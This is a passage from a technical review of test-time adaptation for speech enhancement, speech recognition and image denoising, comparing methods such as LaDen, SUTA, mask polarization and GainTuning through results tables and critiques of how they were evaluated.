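Least squares on the source pairs gives A. In the target domain, Ay′ serves as the pseudo-clean target, and adaptation moves the embedding of the enhancer's output closer to it. Errors in Ay′ come from A rather than the enhancer, so adaptation doesn't simply reinforce the enhancer's own errors.

The matrix works well on data it was not fitted on. The cosine similarity to the clean embedding (1 means the same direction) rose from 0.906 to 0.993 for speech in unfamiliar noise, and from 0.763 to 0.973 in a test with new voices. However, one average per recording contains little information about when each sound occurs, so LaDen adds a loss that keeps the loudness contour close to that of a simple classical denoiser.

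The gains in enhancement were small. Across all test sets, LaDen raised the average PESQ of a simple masking network from 2.05 to 2.13, while RemixIT raised it to 2.06. For CMGAN, a stronger network, PESQ rose from 2.60 to 2.62 and SI-SDR from 11.32 to 12.09 dB. Most of the benefit came with new speakers and languages. When only the noise was new, neither network's PESQ improved in the main comparison.

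The paper concludes that the original network already performs well in new noise. The PESQ scores support this, since CMGAN scored 2.70 in the new noise and a version trained on that noise scored 2.76. But their SI-SDR scores were 4.1 and 11.8 dB, so by that measure the original network still had much room to improve.

In *Continual Residual Memory for Gradient-Free Test-Time Adaptation in Speech Enhancement*, Shan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran LaDen on CMGAN. PESQ stayed at 3.00 on one test set and 2.16 on another, but fell from 2.62 to 2.57 in a third test, where only the noise was new. SI-SDR rose by 0.6 dB in the third test and hardly changed in the others.

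The two methods also deal with drift differently. LaDen moves the enhancer's weights partway back to their original values after every update, while Shan and colleagues' own method never changes them. Instead, a small add-on network, trained on source pairs, sets how much of the removed sound to put back at each moment and frequency, up to 10%. It also uses a memory of what the enhancer removed from earlier recordings. This raised PESQ from 3.00 to 3.11 on the DNS test set, but 0.07 of the gain came from the add-on without the memory. Filling the memory beforehand with 2,620 recordings from another domain left the score unchanged.

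### Generating noisy speech from 40 recordings

Another way to avoid faulty targets is to start from truly clean speech and generate only the noise. In *Universal Robust Speech Adaptation for Cross-Domain Speech Recognition and Enhancement*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this with URSA-GAN, which extends UNA-GAN's simulation approach. If the generated noise is unrealistic, the training inputs will be worse, but the clean targets will still be correct.

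URSA-GAN needs 40 noisy recordings from the target domain. One encoder summarizes the noise in a recording, and another summarizes the effect of the microphone. A generator uses both summaries to turn clean source speech into the same sentence as it might sound in the target domain. Small random changes to the summaries add variety. An ordinary enhancer or recognizer is then fine-tuned on the generated pairs.

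| PESQ | VoiceBank-DEMAND | New noise and microphone |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.05 | 1.99 |
| RemixIT-style remixing | 3.07 | – |
| UNA-GAN | 3.09 | 2.21 |
| URSA-GAN | 3.16 | 2.30 |
| Trained on target pairs | 3.11 | 2.66 |

On VoiceBank-DEMAND, URSA-GAN beat even the network trained on target pairs, which had only a small amount of real data to train on. In the harder test, URSA-GAN closed 46% of the gap to the reference network. Stronger enhancers gained less on VoiceBank-DEMAND. The PESQ of SEMamba, the best of the three enhancers in the paper, rose from 3.71 to 3.74.

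In the harder test, adaptation also lowered the character error rate of the smallest Whisper model from 32.43% to 27.19%. The error rate fell from 35.83% to 28.51% at an SNR of 0 dB but rose slightly at 10 dB, from 20.53% to 21.01%. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to subtle artefacts in the generated speech.

### Failures that need a clean reference to detect

Some failures are detectable on the device itself. If the network only copies its input, its output is almost identical to the recording, and if it ignores its input, different recordings produce similar outputs. Leftover noise is also fairly easy to detect. In a listening test with 32 people, Leglaive and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the DNSMOS background score and the listeners' ratings of the background.

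Lost speech is much harder to notice. The training loss can't reveal it, because a student that copies the teacher's omissions still has a low loss. STOI would show it but needs the clean speech. DNSMOS doesn't need the clean speech, but in Leglaive and colleagues' test, its scores for speech and overall quality correlated at most 0.50 with the listeners' ratings. It had been trained on other kinds of recordings, and it gave pure white noise an overall score of 2.22, not far below the 2.91 it gave clean speech.

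Training an enhancer to raise such a score makes the score useless as a check. One team in the dinner-party challenge trained its system to raise DNSMOS. Of the four systems in the listening test, it had the highest overall DNSMOS score (3.56, against 2.84 for the untreated recordings), but listeners rated it worst. They also rated RemixIT's output below the untreated recordings, although the two had the same DNSMOS score. Only one system improved on the untreated recordings, and it combined RemixIT with several other techniques, including target noise simulated by UNA-GAN.

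One precaution is to reject doubtful estimates before training. *RemixIT-TSE* (2026) applies RemixIT to extracting one known speaker from a mixture, where an estimate may contain the wrong person's voice. It keeps only estimates that pass both a similarity test and an error-rate test. The similarity test requires a sample of the wanted voice, which an ordinary enhancer doesn't have.

Leglaive and colleagues had more success with a simulated test set. They mixed clean speech from elsewhere with noise from pauses in the dinner parties, added room echo, and matched the SNRs to the real recordings. SI-SDR, PESQ and STOI on this set ranked the systems in an order consistent with the listeners' ratings. The better version of RemixIT raised SI-SDR from 6.6 to 10.1 dB compared with the untreated mixtures but lowered STOI from 0.71 to 0.68, a weakness that SI-SDR alone would have hidden.

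## Adapting to a single recording or image

Most of the methods so far learn from a collection of target data. A phone that has just received one voice message from a noisy street has only that message. Single-input adaptation changes the network to suit this one recording or image, produces the output, and then discards the changes:

1. Start from the original weights.
2. Process the input and compute a loss that needs no clean reference.
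3. Change some of the weights to lower the loss, and repeat from step 2 a few times.
4. Process the input once more with the adapted network.
5. Restore the original weights.

The last step rules out drift and forgetting, but it also means that one input has to supply everything the network learns.

The hard part is choosing a loss. Comparing the output with the noisy input doesn't work, because the network could bring that loss to zero by copying the input. Researchers have instead tried losses based on auxiliary tasks, the certainty of the network's predictions, models of clean speech and statistical estimates of the error. Several of these methods need more than the single input.

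### An auxiliary task built into training

Test-time training gives the network a second task whose correct answer is the noisy recording. In *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement*, Behera, Easow and colleagues (2025) use a Y-shaped network, in which a shared encoder feeds a main branch that removes noise and an auxiliary branch that performs the second task. In one version, the auxiliary branch fills in hidden patches of the noisy spectrogram. In two others, it must recover the noisy recording from a copy with more noise added.

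The main and auxiliary branches share an encoder and are trained together on 500 hours of speech. On a new recording, only the auxiliary loss can be computed, so it is used to update the encoder and the auxiliary branch while the main branch stays fixed. This helps only if the two tasks need similar features.

The table gives results on the VoiceBank-DEMAND test set for the version that adds real noise.

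| Version | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 1.971 | 92.1% |
| Ordinary training | 2.961 | 93.0% |
| Training with both branches, no adaptation | 2.981 | 93.5% |
| Adapted, reset after each recording | 2.982 | 93.5% |
| Adapted, weights carried over | 3.081 | 93.3% |
| Weights carried over, five recordings per update | 3.145 | 92.6% |

Adapting to one recording at a time changed almost nothing. The PESQ gain came from carrying the weights over from one recording to the next, which also reduced intelligibility somewhat. Behera and colleagues found that adding the four previous recordings to each update worked better than taking more steps on the current one. They attribute the difference to overfitting to a single recording's noise. The added noise came from the same collection as the test noise, though from other places, which may partly explain why it worked better than Gaussian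 noise. Adaptation with Gaussian noise raised PESQ by at most 0.016.

On real recordings, adaptation never changed the overall DNSMOS score by more than 0.006. The learning rate with real added noise was a hundredth of the rate on VoiceBank-DEMAND, so the weights can hardly have changed. Test-time training also can't adapt a trained network that lacks the auxiliary branch.

### Lower entropy in speech recognisers

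A recogniser's uncertainty can serve as a loss without any change to its training. The usual measure is the entropy of the probabilities p that it assigns to the possible outputs:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Minimizing the entropy of a model's output shifts probability toward a single answer. If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. It falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero when they are 1 and 0. Tent, a method that Wang and colleagues tested on corrupted images, minimizes the entropy of a classifier's output.

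*Listen, Adapt, Better WER* (2022) introduced the approach for single utterances under the name SUTA. Its loss, which *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech* (2024) gives in full, combines the average entropy over all time frames with a class-confusion term C, in the proportions 0.3 and 0.7. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of character j in frame i, then

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ Pᵢⱼ Pᵢₖ = Σᵢ ( 1 − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ² )

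The two forms are equal because the probabilities in each frame add up to one. C is another measure of uncertainty. It is 0.48 when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.18 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. SUTA also flattens the probabilities before computing the loss, so that frames with a nearly certain output still influence the update. On noisy speech from the CHiME collection, SUTA lowered the WER from 31.2% to 25.0%, while training on the recogniser's own transcripts lowered it only to 30.4%.

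SUTA treats the frames as independent, which doesn't suit Whisper, where each token depends on the ones before it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive the correct gradient for this case. Let π(w) be the probability of a transcript w, and h(w) the sum of the entropies at each of its tokens. The total entropy is the average of h(w) over all transcripts, and its gradient is

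∇H = E[ h(w) ∇log π(w) ] + E[ ∇h(w) ]

Suppose "the" and "a" are equally likely to open a sentence, and the rest of the sentence is certain after "the" but uncertain after "a". The term with ∇h(w) makes the continuation after "a" more certain. The term with ∇log π(w) makes "the" more likely as the opening word. Earlier methods for such recognisers generally used only one of the two terms.

For each utterance, Huang and colleagues generate 16 transcripts, update only the layer-normalization weights, and repeat this ten times. Their best version generates the transcripts with beam search, which keeps several promising partial transcripts instead of choosing only the most likely token at each step. The table gives the WER of Whisper Base at 10 dB.

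| Noise | No adaptation | Beam search only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 27.37% | 24.72% | 23.16% |
| Typing | 17.77% | 16.17% | 14.86% |
| Average of ten noises | 22.53% | – | 19.15% |

For the two noise types tested with beam search alone as a control, beam search accounted for more than half of the improvement. On clean Polish speech, it did better than adaptation, with a WER of 22.08% against 23.20%. In noise, adaptation still improved on beam search. The largest Whisper model also benefited from adaptation, with its WER in Gaussian noise falling from 8.54% to 7.56%. Some corrections repaired whole phrases, as when Whisper's transcript changed from "in a fleet and agent" to "an athlete and a giant" after adaptation.

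Entropy minimization increases recognition errors when the model's most likely word is wrong, because each update strengthens the error. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, selected the 100 utterances in Gaussian noise on which Whisper Tiny was most confident. Its WER on these was 83.61%, compared with 45.06% for the whole test set, and adapting it with SUTA raised the WER to 122.37%. SUTA may have failed partly because it was designed for another kind of recogniser, but Whisper Tiny was also inaccurate on these utterances before adaptation, despite its high confidence.

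Fang and colleagues base their loss on scores from a separate network, CLAP, which was trained to match sounds with text. They insert four trainable vectors at the start of the recogniser's decoder input and sample four transcripts in addition to the original. CLAP scores how well each transcript fits the audio, and one update then makes transcripts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. For Whisper Tiny in eight noises at 10 dB, the table compares this method with SUTA and with SGEM, which minimises a form of entropy over whole sequences.

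| Method | Average WER | Babble | Neighbours | Time per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.71% | 36.85% | 40.77% | – |
| SUTA | 32.27% | 40.12% | 33.75% | 1.69 s |
| SGEM | 30.22% | 33.92% | 36.13% | 0.78 s |
| CLAP score | 28.64% | 31.39% | 35.81% | 0.72 s |

On the 100 confident utterances, the CLAP method lowered the WER to 45.17%. CLAP scores are only a rough measure of transcript quality, as their rank correlation with the true WER was −0.43. The comparison did not include unadapted Whisper with beam search, so the gain over that baseline may be smaller.

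### Sharper masks in speech enhancers

A speech enhancer outputs a signal instead of probabilities, so it has no entropy to minimize in this sense. Many enhancers, however, compute a mask, which sets a gain for each patch of time and frequency, near 1 for speech and near 0 for noise. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Mask Polarization*, Raichle, Amini and Yang (2026) observed that in unfamiliar conditions the mask values cluster in the middle of this range, so the enhancer removes only part of the noise and also removes part of the speech.

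Their method restores the two extremes as follows:

1. Compute the mask M and the enhanced spectrogram X̂.
2. Average the 32 quietest time frames of the recording to get a noise estimate N̂.
3. Compute a reference mask X̂ / (X̂ + N̂).
4. Sort the values of both masks by size and average the differences between values of the same rank, which gives the Wasserstein distance.
5. Add a small penalty for negative mask values, and update the normalization and output layers.
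6. Move the weights 20% of the way back to their original values.

Suppose the noise estimate is 1. A patch of speech with magnitude 10 and a mask value of 0.6 has an output of 6, so its reference value is 6/7 = 0.86. A patch of noise with magnitude 1 and a mask value of 0.4 has an output of 0.4, so its reference value is 0.4/1.4 = 0.29. The two patches' reference values are much further apart than their mask values.

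Comparing sorted values determines how many patches the enhancer should keep, but not which ones. Raichle and colleagues chose this method because their noise estimate is too crude for a patch-by-patch comparison. Babble is likely to be a problem because the quietest frames don't include its louder moments. For example, a burst of background speech with magnitude 5 and a mask value of 0.5 has a reference value of 2.5/3.5 = 0.71, which favours keeping more of the burst.

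The table shows what each part of the method contributes for a simple masking network.

| Version | VoiceBank-DEMAND: PESQ | SI-SDR | German speech: PESQ | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.424 | 11.49 dB | 1.806 | 11.67 dB |
| Wasserstein distance only | 2.433 | 10.46 dB | 1.859 | 7.46 dB |
| With the penalty | 2.304 | 10.81 dB | 1.907 | 9.37 dB |
| With the penalty and step 6 | 2.489 | 11.74 dB | 1.881 | 11.86 dB |

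Without step 6, sharper masks improved PESQ on German speech but damaged the waveform by more than 4 dB. Averaged over nine test sets, the complete method raised PESQ from 2.05 to 2.10 for this network and from 2.60 to 2.64 for the stronger CMGAN. These gains are about as large as LaDen's, and the method needs no additional network.

Mask polarization carries its weights over from one recording to the next throughout the test set, so it is not strictly a single-input method. But Step 6 leaves only 80% of each change after one update and about 11% after ten, so the enhancer's adaptation depends mostly on the latest recordings.

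### A prior over clean speech

*Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior*, by Kammoun, Leglaive and colleagues, adapts a speech enhancer using a second network, the prior. The enhancer works on the output of an audio codec, which converts sound into a sequence of vectors and back. The prior was trained on clean speech to predict each vector from the ones before it. For time t, it gives an expected vector μₜ and a covariance matrix Vₜ, which describes how much clean speech usually differs from μₜ.

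The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the enhanced speech and the prior. With f(y) for the enhancer's output and the constant terms left out, it is approximately

L = ½ Σₜ (μₜ − fₜ(y))ᵀ Vₜ⁻¹ (μₜ − fₜ(y))

Suppose the prior expects a single number to be 2 and the enhancer outputs 5. The loss is 4.5 if the prior's variance is 1, but only 0.5 if the variance is 9. Adaptation therefore corrects the enhancer most where clean speech is most predictable.

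Kammoun and colleagues pick one second of the recording at random, update the enhancer in up to 20 small steps to lower this loss, and then process the whole recording with the adapted enhancer. During adaptation, the method needs the prior but no source data.

The loss does not require the output to match the recording, so an output that always equals the prior's prediction has the lowest possible loss, whatever the person said. The first few adaptation steps tend to remove leftover noise, but later steps make the output worse on average, so the result depends on stopping early enough.

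The table gives overall DNSMOS scores. For each recording, the best step is the highest-scoring checkpoint, with checkpoints taken every two steps. The predicted step comes from a simple regression whose only input is how probable the unadapted output is under the prior.

| Test recordings | Type of noise | Before adaptation | Change at the predicted step | Change at the best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
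| DNS Challenge, real | New | 3.09 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| TIMIT-DEMAND | New | 3.00 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| EARS-WHAM | Familiar | 3.24 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Libri1Mix | Familiar | 3.28 | +0.03 | +0.08 |

The gains reported for the best step are too high because the same DNSMOS score is used both to select the step and to measure the gain. Step 0 is among the candidates, so the change can never be negative. If adaptation had no real effect and the scores at the ten later checkpoints varied independently around the starting score with a standard deviation of 0.05, choosing the best one would still give an average gain of about 0.08. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the inflation is probably smaller, but gains of 0.08 or 0.09 are still weak evidence of an improvement.

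The result at the predicted step is closer to what a user would get, but the regression was trained on the results for the DNS recordings, so the +0.05 is not an independent test. On these recordings, the background score rose by 0.15 and the speech score fell by 0.02, which suggests that the enhancer removed more noise but slightly degraded the voice.

Adaptation can also damage outputs that are already good. Kammoun and colleagues divided the recordings into four groups by how probable the unadapted output was under the prior. The least probable group improved the most and needed the most steps, while the most probable group improved little or got worse. A device would do better not to adapt to recordings in the most probable group, which it can identify with little computation from the prior's initial score.

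### Losses for a single noisy image

An image contains thousands of noisy pixels, so the noise statistics can partly replace the missing reference. *Adaptive Denoising via GainTuning* (Mohan, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) compares three losses that use these statistics.

The blind-spot loss hides a pixel from the network and measures how well the network predicts its noisy value from the other pixels. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the other pixels contain no information about the hidden pixel's noise. The noise then adds only a constant σ² to the expected loss, so the network can lower the loss only by predicting the clean value better. The method works for any noise distribution, but spatially correlated noise violates the independence assumption.

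Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) gives the true mean squared error without the clean image. For N pixels and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it is

SURE = ‖y − f(y)‖² / N − σ² + (2σ² / N) Σₖ ∂f(y)ₖ / ∂yₖ

The derivatives measure how much each output pixel changes when the same pixel in the noisy input changes. If the network copies its input, the first term is zero and every derivative is 1, so SURE equals σ², the correct error for an image that has not been denoised.

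The single-gain denoiser from earlier shows how adaptation with SURE works. Its derivative is the gain g. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the noisy input has a variance of 2, so the expected value of SURE is

2(1 − g)² − 1 + 2g

SURE is 0.68 at the old gain of 0.8 and 0.50 at the best gain of 0.5. These values equal the true errors, so minimizing SURE finds the right gain. But the formula requires the noise level. If the user enters a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the minimum moves to a gain of 0.875, where the true error is 0.78, so adaptation would make the output worse than it was at the old gain.

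Noise resampling denoises the image, adds artificial noise to this first estimate, and trains the network to recover the estimate. The single-gain denoiser's first estimate has a variance of 1.28. Training the denoiser to recover it from added noise with a variance of 1 gives a gain of 1.28/2.28 = 0.56, and the true error falls to 0.51. RemixIT raised the gain in the same example because it reused the denoiser's weak noise estimate. As with SURE, the user has to know the noise.

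With any of the three losses, a large network can still overfit if every weight is trainable, because it can memorise the noise in one image. GainTuning instead trains only one number per channel, the gain, which multiplies all the weights in that channel. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels then has 64 trainable gains instead of 36,864 trainable weights. Over a whole network, the gains are about 0.1% of the parameters.

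The table shows PSNR on 12 photographs with more noise than the network's training images, using SURE as the loss.

| Denoiser | σ = 70 | σ = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on σ = 0–55 | 22.45 dB | 18.48 dB |
| The same, with gains tuned for each image | 25.54 dB | 24.57 dB |
| Bias-free, no adaptation | 25.59 dB | 24.94 dB |
| Trained on σ = 0–100 | 25.50 dB | 24.88 dB |

Tuning the gains removed nearly all of the mismatch, largely by reducing the network's net bias, which had caused the failure. A bias-free network achieves the same result without the extra computation, so these figures only weakly support adapting to noise level alone.

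GainTuning is more useful when the image content differs from the training data. A denoiser trained only on artificial images made of flat patches improved from 27.31 to 28.60 dB on photographs, and one trained on ordinary photographs improved from 30.02 to 30.73 dB on scanned documents. But in these tests, a network trained from scratch on the single test image did better, and on urban scenes, tuning all the weights worked better than tuning the gains. Mohan, Vincent and colleagues found that repetitive images benefit most from adaptation, since each repetition is another example of the same pattern. Such images can support more trainable weights.

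On electron microscope images of a platinum nanoparticle, with a PSNR of only about 3 dB, tuning all the weights caused heavy overfitting. Tuning only the gains with the blind-spot loss recovered the pattern of atoms beneath the particle. Noise resampling did not, probably because the pattern was already missing from the first estimate. Self-training on speech has the same weakness, since it never recovers sounds that the teacher removes.

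When the noise and content were familiar, tuning the gains added only about 0.1 dB, but it rarely made images worse. In 412 trials with DnCNN and SURE, three images got worse, by at most about 0.02 dB. Fine-tuning on a few pairs made images worse far more often in Wattad and colleagues' tests, although those tests used real camera noise, which is harder to describe than Gaussian noise of a known level.

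### Rain, haze and a second photograph

Rain, snow and haze are not independent from pixel to pixel, so the losses above don't suit them. *DDTNet* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) instead creates training pairs by extracting the weather pattern from a target image and applying it to a clean image of another scene. One training pass over these pairs then adapts an existing restoration network.

They tested this on three networks that each handle all three kinds of weather. The table gives average PSNR on two collections of real photographs.

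| Restoration network | WeatherStream: before | After | WeatherBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptIR | 21.13 dB | 22.22 dB | 21.20 dB | 21.97 dB |
| AdaIR | 20.92 dB | 22.36 dB | 21.39 dB | 21.51 dB |
| DFPIR | 21.19 dB | 22.13 dB | 19.87 dB | 20.91 dB |

The average gain is 1.16 dB on WeatherStream and 0.64 dB on WeatherBench. Poorly generated pairs can lower scores by much more than this. StyleSSP, a rival method of transferring the weather, lowered the average by 2.7 to 5.6 dB. Even with DDTNet, the scores for haze on WeatherBench stayed below 14 dB.

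This method uses the whole set of target images as well as clean source images, although Lin, Tsai and colleagues call it test-time adaptation. It is more similar to UNA-GAN, which simulates target noise on clean speech, than to adaptation to one photograph.

*MatRes* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) needs only one extra image, a good photograph of the same scene, which may be taken from another angle. It uses a matching network to align the poor photograph with the good one, then trains a small adapter so that the restored image resembles the good photograph wherever the two overlap. PSNR rose by about 3 to 6 dB for every combination of matching and restoration network. In one denoising test, Restormer improved from 31.81 to 35.57 dB.

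These gains are hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues calculate PSNR against the same good photograph used in the loss. A higher PSNR means that the output moved closer to that photograph, which is what the adapter was trained to do. The unadapted DnCNN's PSNR also varied from 27.72 to 31.62 dB depending on the matching network, so the quality of the alignment probably affects the scores.

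Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTTIR*, need no second image and no separate adaptation stage. Their network contains small filters, called fast weights, that change while it processes an image. At each stage, learned layers compute the current features K and target features V from the degraded image. The network then updates the filter W to raise the agreement between its output and V:

W ← W + η ∂⟨W∗K, V⟩ / ∂W

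The asterisk stands for convolution, η is the step size, and scaling constants are left out. If K, V and W are single numbers, with K = 2, V = 3 and η = 0.1, the update adds 0.6 to W. The update helps because ordinary training on clean and degraded pairs has taught the other layers to compute suitable targets. At test time, the network needs only the image.

The method averaged 32.35 dB on five rain-removal test sets, 0.38 dB more than the next best method, and 29.57 dB on two raindrop sets, 0.97 dB more. However, Zheng and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, and most of the tests resembled the training data. The main exception is a low-light test in which a network trained on one collection scored 30.78 dB on another, almost 3 dB more than the next best method. This is encouraging, but the test involved dark photographs rather than a change of noise.

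### Time per input and when to stop

The table compares what the methods need and how they limit adaptation. A dash means that the work gives no directly comparable time.

| Method | Needed besides the input | Reported time | Limit on adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Auxiliary branch; earlier recordings for a clear gain | – | Small updates |
| Entropy minimization for Whisper | Nothing | – | 10 steps |
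| CLAP score | CLAP | 0.72 s per utterance | 1 step |
| Mask polarization | Earlier recordings | 7 ms per second of audio | Weights move back after each step |
| Speech prior | Model of clean speech | – | Up to 20 steps, with a predicted stop |
| GainTuning | Noise level, for SURE and resampling | – | Few trainable numbers |
| DDTNet | Many target images and clean source images | 33 ms to generate each small image, plus training | One pass |
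| *MatRes* | Good photograph of the scene | – | Until the matching loss stops falling |
| TTTIR | Nothing | Part of normal processing | Fixed number of updates |

Mask polarization is the most practical speech method for live use. The unadapted enhancer takes 5 ms per second of audio on the same graphics processor, RemixIT 11 ms and LaDen 68 ms. A hearing aid has far less computing power, but the ratios between these times are a rough guide. Adapting Whisper is more suitable for recordings that don't need immediate transcription. Replacing CLAP with a large language model as the judge raised the time for Whisper Tiny from about 0.5 to 4.2 seconds per utterance, but lowered the WER in Gaussian noise only from 36.65% to 36.35%.

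Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because most adaptation methods for speech store the network's intermediate values to compute gradients. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes E-BATS, which avoids this storage by adjusting a few input vectors without gradients or changes to the recogniser's weights.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps, but the right number varies. In Huang and colleagues' test with Gaussian noise, Whisper's WER kept falling up to 20 steps, the most they tried. In *SLM-TTA* (2025), entropy minimization lowered a spoken language model's WER from 5.83% to 5.47% and then 5.23% at the first two checkpoints, but it rose to 5.49% at the third. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the WER kept falling, from 5.54% to 5.23% to 4.99%. The reported improvement of 0.84 points comes from the best checkpoint, which a user could not identify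 without a transcript.

Stopping when the loss levels off works only if a lower loss means better output. Entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of a wrong word, and the speech prior's loss can keep falling as the output becomes less faithful to the recording. SURE is safer because it estimates the true error, but it does so only for a network chosen independently of the image. Once the network has trained on that image's noise, SURE underestimates the error, and this bias can grow with the number of trainable weights.
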